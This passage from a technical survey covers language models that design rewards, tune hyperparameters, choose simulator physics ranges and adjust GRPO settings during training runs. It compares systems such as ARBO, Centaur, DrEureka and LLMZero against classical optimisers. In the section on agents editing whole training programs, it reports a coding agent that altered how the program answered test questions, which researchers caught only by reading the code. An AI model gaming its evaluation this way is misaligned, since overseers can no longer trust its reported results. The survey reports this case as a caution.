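ARBO's rate is 29.9% higher than the average of the other five, and 16% higher than Eureka's, the best of them. Of those five, Eureka beat every method designed to improve on its greedy selection, the reverse of the results in RF-Agent's and R2E's own comparisons. The settings differed, since Eureka and REvolve wrote four rewards per round here instead of 16, and each figure is the best score a search reached with one training seed. The conflict is still a good reason to wait for independent comparisons before choosing a more complicated method.

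ARBO's largest advantage was on a simulated power grid, where a policy must keep electricity flowing for four weeks. Its score was 192.8% above the average of the other methods, but this percentage is hard to interpret because scores range from −100 to 100, with zero set at the result of doing nothing. The number of scenarios completed is more informative. ARBO's policy completed the most of the 16 four-week scenarios, ShinkaEvolve's completed a few, and the others completed none. The policies had not trained on these scenarios, but the search used scores on them to select rewards.

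ARBO's advantage shrank where feedback was plentiful. On robot walking, with 72 rewards, it led early, but the other methods nearly caught up. On traffic lights, where the delay is known at every step, it finished slightly below their average.

Li, Tan and Wang then removed parts of ARBO, using one task from each of the four areas. Seven reduced versions lost an average of 29.6% of ARBO's gain, ranging from 6.0% on traffic to 57.7% on the power grid. Removing the log of results hurt more than removing the agent's notes on every task. Letting a retrieval program choose which records the agent saw also lowered the scores, but usually by less than removing the records. On the power grid, the hardest task, most of ARBO's gain disappeared when the schedule included no requests for new ideas. Most of it also disappeared when a standard coding agent with the same model and budget replaced the whole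 system, so access to tools alone was not enough on that task.

The method also needs a capable designer model. MiniMax-Text-01, a model without step-by-step reasoning, brought almost no improvement. On most tasks, it used the whole budget without finding a reward that beat the reference or could train a successful policy. A compressed version of Qwen3-32B also did poorly, especially on manipulation.

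ARBO used about 177,000 input tokens and 22,000 output tokens per candidate, compared with about 4,000 and 3,500 for Eureka. The extra tokens are easy to justify on the two-handed tasks if they save training runs, since training one candidate took about an hour on average. In every difficulty group, ARBO's average after 64 rewards was already higher than the other methods' after 128. The extra tokens are harder to justify for traffic lights, where some candidates trained in nine minutes and the simpler methods did just as well.

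## Choosing hyperparameters and other settings between runs

The searches described so far change the reward and keep the training settings that people had already tuned. On a new task, those settings need a search too. Other programs have been tuning hyperparameters for years and are strong alternatives to language models.

### How a language model proposes the next settings

An early study, *Using Large Language Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, found that language models beat existing methods early in a search. It proposed letting the model rewrite the training code as well as the settings. Liu, Gao and Li (2025) built AgentHPO, an agent that reads a task description, runs an experiment and chooses the next settings from the record of past trials. On 12 machine-learning tasks, it matched and often beat the best human trials.

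*Small LLMs with Expert Blocks Are Good Enough for Hyperparamter Tuning* (Naphade, Bansal and Pareek, 2025) describes one version of this loop in detail.

1. A language model receives the goal, the allowed range of each hyperparameter and an analysis of the runs so far. It writes a complete list of settings.
2. A program trains with those settings and logs the results.
3. An ordinary program, with no language model, condenses the log into a short report. The report gives the latest score and trend, the values tried for each hyperparameter, the parts of each range still unexplored, and what changed since the previous run.
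4. A language model reads the report, names the main problem, picks the one hyperparameter most likely to fix it, and explains why. This analysis goes back into the first step.

The third step is there because small models gave widely varying answers when Naphade and colleagues repeatedly asked them for a learning rate with the same prompt. Given the report and ten trials, models of 14 and 32 billion parameters came within 0.9 percentage points of GPT-4 on average over six tasks, none of them in reinforcement learning.

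An invented example with PPO shows what the model can use.

| Run | Learning rate | Entropy coefficient | Final success | Training log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 20% | Success reaches 45%, then collapses |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0 | 50% | Success rises steadily, then stops; actions have almost no randomness left |
| 3 (proposed) | 0.0003 | 0.005 | | |

The collapse in the first run suggests that the updates were too large, so the model lowers the learning rate. In the second run, the policy has stopped exploring, so the model keeps the learning rate and raises the entropy coefficient. A classical method would use only the settings and the final success rates.

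### Three classical methods

Random search draws every setting independently from its allowed range and keeps the best result. All its trials can run at once. According to *Optuna vs Code Llama* (2025), it works well with few hyperparameters but takes more computation as their number grows.

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) divides past trials into good and bad ones and estimates how the settings are distributed in each group. It then proposes values that are common among the good trials and rare among the bad ones. It needs random trials to start from, ten by default in the tuning program Optuna.

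CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution. The distribution's mean is the current best guess, its step size sets how far proposals spread around the mean, and its covariance matrix records which settings should change together. After some trials, CMA-ES moves the mean towards the better settings and adjusts the step size and covariance matrix. For example, if high learning rates worked only with large batches, new proposals will tend to raise both.

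### A comparison on language-model pretraining

The most detailed comparison of the two approaches is *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026). It tunes hyperparameters for pretraining a language model with about 50 million parameters, rather than for reinforcement learning. The task comes from autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's public project in which an agent keeps improving a training script. The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

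Each trial trained for five minutes. Every method had 24 hours of training time, enough for about 300 full trials, and ran with three seeds. A program extracted 14 hyperparameters from the script, including the network's depth, two batch sizes and four learning rates, and the researchers set the range for each by hand. Some combinations exceeded the 80 GB memory limit, and those trials crashed within half a minute.

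Four of the nine methods were classical: the three above and SMAC, which predicts scores with a random forest. Four others relied on a language model. Two of these were versions of LLAMBO, in which a language model predicts how well candidate settings will score. In the third, the model chose values for the 14 settings directly, and in the fourth, it could rewrite the whole training script. The ninth method, Centaur, combines a language model with CMA-ES. The main tests used Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, and the table also includes two methods with Claude Opus 4.6.

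| Method | Average best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Rewriting the script, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Rewriting the script, Qwen | 0.9814 | 12% |
| LLAMBO (original design), Qwen | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| LLAMBO (Optuna version), Qwen | 0.9882 | 61% |
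| Choosing the 14 settings, Qwen | 0.9904 | 1% |

Every search started from settings that score about 0.991, so Qwen hardly improved on them when it chose the 14 settings directly. It almost never ran out of memory, but its average step from one trial to the next was only about a seventh of TPE's. By contrast, LLAMBO's original design ran out of memory in 48% of trials, nearly as often as random search, even though it was given its earlier crashes. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding crashes matters more than trying varied settings. But the method with the fewest crashes finished last, so a search also has to move far enough from its starting point.

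Opus 4.6 did much better when it rewrote the script. Its average of 0.9770 is practically the same as TPE's 0.9768, since results typically varied by about 0.002 between seeds. TPE is the simpler choice here because it gets the same result without a language model.

Ferreira and colleagues have since added newer models and raised the number of seeds to between five and eight. In the updated results, TPE averages 0.9755, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 average 0.9757 and 0.9752 when they choose the 14 settings directly. The large gap in the original comparison therefore came mostly from using a weaker model. With about 300 trials, neither approach has a clear advantage.

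### Centaur: sharing the optimizer's state

Centaur is an attempt to combine CMA-ES's exact record of what it has learned from past trials with a language model's considerable knowledge of training neural networks. CMA-ES has no information about what the settings mean, and the language model, as the memory crashes suggest, may not keep track of a long history.

CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. On about 30% of trials, the language model receives the proposal along with CMA-ES's mean, step size and covariance matrix, the five best configurations so far and the last 20 trials. It can accept the proposal or replace it, but Qwen replaced it every time. CMA-ES updates its distribution with the result of every trial, so the language model's choices also influence later proposals.

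In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware better. It also changed the attention pattern so that every layer attends to only a short stretch of the text instead of all of it, which saves memory, and raised one of the learning rates from 0.208 to 0.3. The trial got the best score in that search so far. CMA-ES could have found these values only by chance, because its only inputs are numbers and scores.

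The language model's overall contribution is less clear. In the search that Ferreira and colleagues examined most closely, it chose the settings in 32% of the trials but produced only 25% of the new best scores, so it found improvements less often per trial than CMA-ES did. It may still have helped by moving CMA-ES's distribution to a better region, since Centaur's results varied much less between seeds than those of CMA-ES alone. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters did about as well as the larger one. Letting the larger model choose the settings in 80% of the trials worsened the average to 0.9902, much worse than CMA-ES alone.

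Centaur's lead over TPE depends mainly on Opus 4.6. In the updated results, Centaur averages 0.9738 with Opus 4.6, but it does worse than TPE with two other recent models, Opus 4.7 (0.9764) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.9780). With five to eight seeds, this difference between models could be real or due to chance.

### When there is time for only a few trials

Few reinforcement-learning projects can run 300 trials, and two newer tests outside reinforcement learning suggest that language models have an advantage in short searches. In one, from *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), a language-model-based tuner called LLMTuna reached a loss of 0.9780 bits per byte on its tenth trial. TPE reached 0.9808 on its 22nd trial and had not improved by the 30th. This was a single comparison on one training configuration, again in language-model pretraining.

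*Prior or Feedback?* (2026) compared a language model with TPE on adapting neural operators, networks that learn to solve physics equations. With 20 trials to TPE's 25, the language model had the lower test error in five of six comparisons, and TPE's error was typically about twice as high. TPE sampled its first ten trials at random, so earlier results guided only the other 15. It might have caught up with more trials, since the search curves do not show that it had stopped improving.

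### Evidence from reinforcement learning

*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest controlled comparison in reinforcement learning. It compares how well 12 language models and three classical methods tune 30 public research projects, three of them in reinforcement learning. Each search began with one run at the baseline settings, after which the language model or classical method could change the settings five times. Each run used about a tenth of the original training budget. The language models also saw the training logs.

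The score measures how much of the gap between the baseline and the published result the last run closes:

score = (last run − baseline) / (published result − baseline).

If the baseline is 60, the published result 80 and the last run 75, the score is 15/20 = 0.75. Huai and colleagues limit each score to between −1 and 1.

| Method | Average score on the three RL tasks | Average score on all 30 tasks |
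|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| BOHB variant | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| TPE | 0.19 | −0.11 |
| Random search | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

BOHB combines a TPE-like method with short trial runs that eliminate poor settings. The two strongest language models did far better than any classical method on the reinforcement-learning tasks, but the comparison puts classical search at a disadvantage. Five trials are too few for TPE to learn much. Scoring the last run also penalises random search, because anyone using it in practice would keep the best of the five. The language models may also have benefited from having these public projects' published settings in their training data.

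With only three tasks, the exact scores mean little, but the results support using a strong language model when there is time for only a handful of runs. They also support keeping the best settings found so far, because later changes sometimes undid earlier gains.

*Agent²* (Wei, Shan and colleagues, 2025) automated more of the process. Claude Sonnet 3.7 first redesigns the policy's observations, actions and reward, then chooses the learning algorithm, network and hyperparameters. Each stage allows up to five rounds of training and revision on the simulated robots. The researchers compared the results with those from the default settings of three software libraries, using PPO, SAC and TD3. Unlike PPO, SAC and TD3 also learn from stored experience.

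Agent² beat the best available default in 9 of 12 combinations of robot and algorithm, but the size of its gain can depend heavily on which default it is compared with. Its largest gain was on a running humanoid with TD3, where it scored 5,426 and the defaults of the library it was built on scored 548. Another library's defaults scored 5,190 with the same robot and algorithm. On Ant with SAC, that library's defaults scored 5,850, well above Agent²'s 4,372.

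The second stage improved the results in 67% of cases. With PPO on Ant, for example, it raised the score from 3,385 to 3,832. But this stage can change the network as well as the hyperparameters, and Wei and colleagues did not give a classical method the same number of training runs. Their results show that a language model can improve on default settings, but they don't show that it tunes PPO or SAC better than TPE would.

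Coding agents can also run such a search for longer with little supervision. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes an agent that ran fourteen waves of PPO experiments on a four-legged robot while a person set only the broad goals. This single case study shows that the approach is feasible, but not how it compares with other methods.

### Choosing how much to vary the physics

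Some settings belong to the simulator. A robot policy trained with only one value for friction may fail on a real floor. Domain randomisation varies friction, mass, motor strength and other physical quantities during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. If the ranges are too narrow, the real world may fall outside them, and if they are too wide, the policy may not learn at all.

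*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2024) extended Eureka to choose these ranges. It split the work into stages because searching over reward code and physics together would be very inefficient.

1. Eureka designs a reward, with added instructions to make the movement safe and smooth, and trains a first policy.
2. A program tests this policy in simulation while changing one physical quantity at a time. For each quantity, it records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.
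3. GPT-4 reads these limits, decides which quantities to vary, and chooses a range for each. It writes 16 such configurations.
4. Training produces a new policy under each configuration, and the researchers test them all on the real robot.

Suppose the first policy still walks with friction at 0.5, 1 and 5, but falls at 0.1 and 20. The limits for friction are then 0.5 and 5, and GPT-4 may choose a narrower range within them. In the real experiment, GPT-4 chose the lower half of the allowed range for bounciness because bouncing mattered little for the task. It varied gravity only slightly, to imitate gentle slopes.

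In the main test, a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot had to walk along a five-metre track at a target speed of 2 metres per second.

| Reward | Physics ranges | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 |
| DrEureka | None (fixed physics) | 1.21 |
| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 |
| DrEureka | Full range between the tested limits | 1.43 |
| DrEureka | Random ranges within the tested limits | 0.98 |
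| DrEureka | GPT-4's choice without the tested limits | 0.09 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's choice within the limits, average of 16 | 1.66 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's choice within the limits, best of 16 | 1.83 |

With the human-designed ranges, DrEureka's reward was about as good as the human-designed one, so most of the improvement came from DrEureka's physics ranges. GPT-4's knowledge was useful only with the tested limits. Without them, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily that they often triggered the motors' safety cut-off. Random ranges within the same limits worked much less well than GPT-4's. Two classical optimizers, which also had the limits and could learn from repeated tests on the real robot, reached 1.46 and 1.28.

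The comparison with the human design is less even, because the human-designed set-up trained the robot to walk at many speeds, while DrEureka's trained it for just one. The 1.83 also comes from the best of 16 configurations, chosen by testing them on the robot, so the average of 1.66 is a better estimate of what one configuration would achieve. Ma and colleagues had no reliable way to choose among the 16 in simulation, because each policy had trained under different physics.

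In a second task, a robot hand had to turn a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds. DrEureka's policies turned it by 4.7 radians on average and 9.4 at best, compared with 3.2 for the human design. But they dropped the cube after about 16 seconds on average, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20. DrEureka also trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, a task that had no existing human design. The robot stayed on for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, loosely strapped to a person for support, and for over four minutes outdoors with its speed limited.

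### Choosing what the policy observes

A policy can also fail because its observations are hard to use. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the observations and the reward as two functions in one program. The system, LIMEN, trains PPO policies with three seeds for each program and gives the success rate back to the model. It keeps the best program for each combination of observation size and reward complexity so that the designs stay varied. Each search tries 30 programs, with PPO's hyperparameters fixed.

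The tasks included three grid worlds in which the policy normally sees a 7-by-7 patch of squares. LIMEN's programs often gave the policy more direct information, such as the direction and distance to an object or the current stage of the task. On the medium-difficulty grid world, where the policy has to put one object next to another, designing observations and reward together led to 99% success, while changing only the reward led to 19%. On the hardest grid world, the figures were 85% and 1%.

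A robot arm that had to follow a moving target showed the opposite pattern. Changing only the observations gave 0% success, because a reward given only for success was too sparse to learn from. Changing only the reward gave 70%, while changing both gave 45% with the same 30 attempts. The arm's original observations were already good enough, and Jaswal and colleagues suggest that the joint search made them needlessly complicated.

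Feedback was essential to LIMEN. The best of 30 programs that the model wrote without feedback fell far short of LIMEN's on all four tasks tested. But the search was unreliable on the hardest grid world. Two of five searches found programs with success rates of 76% and 69%, while the other three stayed below 10%. The 85% result comes from retraining the best of these five, so a single search would often do much worse.

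Each search took one to seven GPU-hours and cost $3 to $11 in language-model fees. But LIMEN's programs read the simulator's exact state, so a real robot could use these observations only if its sensors provided the same information.

### Designing a robot and teaching it to move

*Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) extends this to the robot's body. GPT-6 Astra first designs the robot from a picture, a list of tasks and data on available motors. The body then stays fixed while the paper's system, RoboForge, works on the robot's behaviour.

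In RoboForge, an agent writes a reference motion, such as the path of each foot during a walk, and a reward for following it. After training, the agent watches the policy and compares the intended motion, the commands sent to the motors and the actual movement. It then revises the motion, the reward or both. It can use at most three training runs per task.

For a high-stepping walk, the first reference motion lifted two diagonally opposite feet at a time. The policy couldn't reproduce it, and the robot's rear legs collapsed. The agent attributed this to the robot not shifting its weight far enough over the supporting legs, and changed the motion to lift one foot at a time. Revising only the reward would have left the policy training on a motion that was too difficult for this robot.

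In a study with 57 participants, RoboForge's policies received an average rating of 3.97 across four robots. A method that revised only the reward received 2.10, and one that kept the first reference motion received 3.60. The reference motion therefore made a much larger difference than the later revisions. Without being told to use reference motions, GPT-6 Astra created them for 16 of 19 tasks and received an average rating of 3.61.

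One of the robots, a small gorilla with eight motors, was also physically built. Its design passed 15 of 23 checks before construction, and people fixed the remaining problems by hand. Once 3D-printed and assembled, the robot walked and waved using policies trained entirely in simulation.

### When to tune several things together

Tuning hyperparameters and the reward together is most useful when nobody knows good values for either. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, tested joint tuning with PPO and SAC on four simulated tasks. On a landing task, they varied one PPO setting and one reward weight together, for several such pairs, and found that the best value of one often depended on the other. Tuning either the reward or the hyperparameters while the other is poorly set can therefore lead to the wrong choice.

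They then compared joint tuning with tuning only the hyperparameters or only the reward weights. Their optimizer, DEHB, trains many configurations for a ninth of the full training length, then trains the promising ones for longer. It trained each configuration with three seeds, since settings that work with one seed may fail with another. The total budget equaled 133 full training runs for PPO and 80 for SAC.

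With the same budget, joint tuning matched separate tuning despite the larger search space. It clearly improved on the published settings in half of the environments and was competitive in the rest. The gains were clearest on the harder tasks, a running humanoid and a robot arm wiping a table, the second of which required choosing seven hyperparameters and seven reward weights at once. Dierkes and colleagues recommend joint tuning as standard practice, but they adjusted only the weights of reward components that people had already chosen. Searching over reward code or observations as well is a much larger problem, and LIMEN's result on the robot arm shows that 30 attempts may not be enough for it.

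On a familiar benchmark with well-tuned hyperparameters, it makes sense to start by changing only the reward. If several quite different rewards all fail, the problem may be the observations or the hyperparameters. On LIMEN's medium grid world, a carefully structured reward with the original observations reached only 2% success during the search, while the original sparse reward with new observations reached 99%. A short test that changes only the observations or only the hyperparameters can reveal such a problem before a joint search. If the final test needs a real robot, DrEureka's staged approach is more practical because most of the search can run in simulation.

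## Adjusting settings during a run when training language models

The searches in the previous section choose settings before a run and mostly keep them until it ends. When the policy is a language model, changing them midway can help. Early in training, the model needs to try varied answers to find some that earn a reward. Later, large updates can undo what it has learned. Its answers may also grow so long that some reach the length limit before the final result and earn no reward. One run can take hundreds of GPU-hours, and starting again with better settings wastes most of that work.

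Teams usually adjust settings during a run by following a schedule that they fix in advance. Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMZERO*, found that most of the recent schedules raise the length limit in stages. Some also raise the number of answers per question or the difficulty of the questions, but the learning rate, KL coefficient and sampling temperature usually stay the same throughout. A fixed schedule can't adapt to problems that arise during the run. In their system, LLMZero, a language model reads the state of the run and decides what to change.

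### What the monitored signals mean

**KL divergence** measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. For a single choice of next token, it is

KL = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x)),

where p is the policy's probability for token x and q is the reference model's. If the reference model gives two tokens 50% each and the policy gives them 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It is zero when the two models agree. GRPO's KL penalty keeps this number small. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the purpose is to prevent reward hacking and a loss of fluency.

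A rising KL divergence isn't a failure in itself, because the policy has to change in order to learn. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, Verma (2026) treats the rise as a failure when the reward keeps increasing while the score on held-out questions falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. KL divergence also depends on which model the policy is compared with. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each stage of training started from the previous stage's checkpoint, and the final KL divergence shrank from one stable stage to the next. It was a poor guide to when to stop because it measured drift from the preceding policy, not from the original model.

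**The gradient norm** is the size of the update computed from the current batch, before the learning rate scales it. A very high value is a sign of instability. A value near zero is harder to interpret. It may mean that all the answers in each group now get the same reward, which leaves GRPO with no differences to learn from. It can also follow a collapse, as in *Deep Research as Rubric*, where one model's gradient norm fell from about 0.15 to 0.003 after the model collapsed.

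**Response length** can grow because the model reasons more or because it pads its answers. Padding is more likely if correctness has stopped improving. Verma traces one form of padding to a loss that averages over tokens, which favours long correct answers over short ones, and recommends changing the loss rather than the reward. A growing share of truncated answers means the length limit has become a problem.

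**Entropy** measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and training can run into problems when it is too high or too low. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied four combinations of model and dataset, using settings known to cause collapse. Each time, the reward collapsed as entropy rose sharply. Removing the updates predicted to raise entropy kept training stable. When the updates predicted to lower entropy were also removed, collapse came even earlier than when no updates were removed. In LLMZero's run on general science questions, by contrast, problems appeared when entropy was low, at about 0.2 compared with a healthy range of 0.7 to 0.8.

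Training systems commonly use one program to generate answers and another to update the model, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports that a growing gap between these probabilities is often the earliest sign of collapse, appearing before entropy or the gradient norm changes.

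**The validation score**, the share of held-out questions that the model gets right, is closest to what the designer wants, but it is noisy. With 500 questions and a score of 33%, the standard error is about two percentage points. The score can also fail to reveal a problem. When entropy fell in the science run, the validation score rose from 62.0% to 62.2%, while the test score dropped from 59.3% to 56.3%.

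### How LLMZero searches

LLMZero builds a tree in which each node is one phase of training with its own settings.

1. It trains the model with default settings and saves checkpoints along the way.
2. It picks a phase to build on, using a variant of the tree-search rule that RF-Agent applies to rewards. If that phase crashed, a language model looks for the error and proposes a fix.
3. Otherwise, a language model called the proposer reads the phase's settings, a summary of its metrics and plots of the training curves. It writes a diagnosis, changes several settings at once and chooses a checkpoint to resume from.
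4. LLMZero trains from that checkpoint with the new settings. It loads the model's weights but resets the optimizer, so momentum from the old settings doesn't carry over.
5. Every 15 minutes, a second language model, the early stopper, compares the validation curve with that of the best run so far. It ends the phase if there is no realistic chance of beating that run.
6. After at most 16 iterations, LLMZero returns the path through the tree that led to the highest validation score.

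Several branches can share an early phase of training without repeating it. LLMZero also begins a new run from scratch when too few have begun that way, so that its runs don't all build on a bad start.

The early stopper ended 36 of 58 phases, which saved an estimated 40% to 60% of the GPU time. Stopping a phase doesn't discard its checkpoints, and the winning music-theory model came from a phase that the early stopper had ended. Without early stopping, the search on that task reached about the same accuracy but used compute less than a third as efficiently.

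Language models often confuse the share of updates that PPO clips with the share of answers that the length limit cuts off, so Fang and colleagues define the metrics in the proposer's prompt. They also tested how much the diagnostic signals contribute, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters. With Claude Opus 4.8, the full system reached 61.5% on music theory, compared with 49.5% when the proposer and early stopper saw only the reward. Default training without any search reached 44.0%. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, the full system reached 39.5%, which is lower than default training.

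### The chemistry run, phase by phase

The best chemistry strategy had five phases. For each phase, the table shows the symptom that prompted it, the main changes, and the best scores. The test score averages three families of questions, so its level isn't comparable with the validation score's.

| Phase | Symptom | Main changes | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (steps 0–59) | None (default settings) | Learning rate 0.00005, KL coefficient 0.001, temperature 1.0 | 29.2% | 33% |
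| 2 (60–79) | Rewards varied little | Temperature 0.85, higher upper clip limit, normalised advantages | 31.0% | 34% |
| 3 (80–116) | KL loss rose 16-fold; answers grew from 1,630 to 2,278 tokens | KL coefficient 0.005, learning rate halved, temperature 0.7 | 33.2% | 37% |
| 4 (117–119) | Truncated answers rose from 3% to 8% | Length limit raised from 6,144 to 7,168 tokens, KL coefficient 0.003 | 32.8% | 39% |
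| 5 (120–180) | Gradient norm below 0.001; validation score flat | Learning rate raised by half, 12 answers per question instead of 8, smaller batch, KL coefficient 0.005 | 35.6% | 41% |

Before the second phase, the proposer diagnosed too little exploration. Raising the clip limit fits that diagnosis because it lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, but lowering the temperature conflicts with it by making the answers less varied. The score still rose, but the model had also trained for longer, so it is unclear which change, if any, helped.

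The third phase is a clearer case. The policy was moving away from the reference model and writing longer answers, with no gain in validation score. A stronger KL penalty and smaller updates both counter this directly. Raising the length limit in the fourth phase addressed truncation just as directly. The validation score then fell by 0.4 points, or only two questions out of 500, and the test score rose. The fifth phase resumed from a checkpoint only three steps into the fourth.

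In the last phase, the proposer raised the learning rate to get off the plateau and raised the KL coefficient to keep the larger updates from causing drift. Sampling more answers per question also makes a learning signal more likely, because the group is more likely to contain both right and wrong answers. If the model gets a question right 5% of the time, about 34% of groups of 8 answers contain both, compared with about 46% of groups of 12.

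Fang and colleagues checked the proposer's diagnoses for the four best strategies against the logs and found every observation correct. But accurate observations don't show that the changes caused the gains. In the music-theory run, the proposer tightened five settings at once, and the validation score fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. It then loosened them, and the score rose to 83.0%. However, the final path included 20 steps from the tight phase and 100 from the loose phase, so part of the recovery may have come from longer training.

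### What one search per task can show

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on four tasks, each with 5,000 training, 500 validation and 500 test questions. The table gives test scores for the model with the best validation score. Random search tried eight sets of settings. The coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, planned its own experiments and could stop runs and resume from checkpoints.

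| Task | Before training | Random search | Coding agent | LLMZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 16.9% | 39.4% | 37.0% | 40.5% |
| Biomedical questions | 31.6% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 42.6% |
| Music theory | 51.4% | 74.4% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| General science | 53.6% | 55.8% | 56.6% | 58.5% |

LLMZero's scores are also 6% to 15% higher, in relative terms, than those of a grid search over the learning rate and the size of the trainable adapter. But Fang and colleagues report only one search per task for each method. On chemistry, LLMZero's lead over random search is 1.1 points, less than the sampling error of the test set, and it used about 10,000 GPU-hours, compared with 4,500 for random search. After eight iterations, LLMZero was behind random search at 37.4%. On general science, grid search found a higher validation score than LLMZero, 65.0% to 64.0%, but the model it chose scored only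 53.0% on the test.

The gains over the untrained model on chemistry and music theory are far too big to be noise. LLMZero also leads on all four tasks, which is some evidence that it is the better search method. The size of its advantage is unknown, because a second search with different seeds could easily move any of these scores by a few points.

LLMZero spent $48 on language-model fees for all four tasks, while the coding agent spent $3,545, mainly because it kept its whole history in the prompt. The fees limited the agent to six to nine iterations per task. But the agent used only about 2,500 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 28,000 for LLMZero. Even at a dollar per GPU-hour, LLMZero's extra computing would cost about seven times what it saved in fees. For a team that pays for its own GPUs, the coding agent may well be better value.

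Nine of the 19 kinds of chemistry question stayed at 0% with every method. Most of them require the model to improve a molecule and write it in a notation called SMILES, which the 4-billion-parameter model couldn't do. When every answer in a group scores zero, GRPO learns nothing from the question, whatever the learning rate or KL coefficient. For such questions, Verma recommends supervised training on examples first, then partial credit if the reward is still stuck at zero.

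### Do some settings only grow while others go up and down?

Fang and colleagues draw a general rule from the four best strategies. These strategies only ever increased what they call capacity settings (the length limit and the number of answers per question), but mostly moved regularisation settings (the learning rate, KL coefficient and temperature) both up and down. They argue that lowering the length limit cuts off reasoning the model has already learned, while the right amount of exploration keeps changing.

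The evidence for the first half is very weak. A setting can reverse direction only if it changes at least twice, and no capacity setting did. The four strategies contain only three changes to capacity settings: the length limit rose once in chemistry and once in music theory, and the number of answers rose once in chemistry. The learning rate and the KL coefficient each changed in 12 of 13 transitions, so they had many more chances to reverse. The prompt also mentioned only increases for the length limit. In a chemistry branch that wasn't part of the best strategy, the proposer did cut the number of answers, from 8 to 4.

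A second experiment gives more evidence about the regularisation settings. Fang and colleagues ran the music-theory strategy as a fixed schedule on the other three tasks. They also tried a schedule that raised only the length limit and the number of answers.

| Task | Music-theory schedule | Capacity only | LLMZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 41.3% | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Biomedical questions | 36.2% | 37.8% | 42.6% |
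| General science | 58.3% | 58.4% | 58.5% |

Changing the learning rate and KL coefficient as well may have helped on chemistry, but not on the other two tasks. The borrowed schedule did about as well as a new search on two of the three tasks. All the tasks used the same model and amount of data, which makes borrowing a schedule easier. Still, trying a schedule that worked on a similar task takes one run, so it makes sense to do that before running a new search.

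### Letting agents change the algorithm

LLMZero does not change GRPO itself. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) let coding agents edit the whole training program to improve a Qwen2.5-Math model on MATH, a set of competition problems. In each cycle, one agent writes a hypothesis and a plan, and a second edits the program, runs it and checks the result. The new program replaces the old one only if it runs correctly and scores higher on the validation set. Agents working in parallel share their conclusions after each cycle.

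With Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 cycles, the best search raised validation accuracy from 52.7% to 71.9%. On the test set, the original program reached 47.8% and the best new one 68.0%, averaged over five training runs. The agents mostly combined published ideas:

- A higher upper limit on PPO's clipping lets promising but unlikely tokens gain probability faster.
- Dividing the loss by a constant instead of the answer's length removes a bias towards long answers.
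- Computing one probability ratio for the whole answer replaces a separate, noisier ratio for every token.

Some programs also dropped or simplified the KL penalty, whose coefficient LLMZero adjusted in almost every transition.

Lange and colleagues ran three searches for each number of parallel workers, so their evidence on repeatability is better than LLMZero's. Two workers reached the single worker's best score in less than half the time, but four brought no further gain. The winning settings could be fragile. Some programs from the two-worker searches had such aggressive hyperparameters that training occasionally diverged on reruns.

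The experiment doesn't separate the value of new algorithms from that of better settings, but one comparison suggests that both matter. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, followed its instructions more strictly and never retuned the hyperparameters after changing the algorithm, which limited its progress. Researchers who give agents the whole program also need to check the results more strictly. In two of three searches with another model, Kimi K3, the agent changed how the program answered test questions, and the researchers noticed only when they read the code.

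### Cheaper alternatives to a tree of runs

Finding one good fixed configuration does not require a language model. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use Bayesian optimization to choose six settings, including the learning rate, clip range and KL coefficient. Their method, JF-HPO, saves time by running most trials on a small model (0.5 to 1 billion parameters) from the same family. It ends a trial if the KL divergence grows by more than 15% per step for five steps in a row, at which point the divergence has at least doubled. It also ends a trial if the reward falls by more than 10% per step, or stays at zero, for five steps. These rules use some of the same signals as LLMZero but are much cruder. LLMZero's early stopper is not allowed to end a phase solely because the KL divergence is rising.

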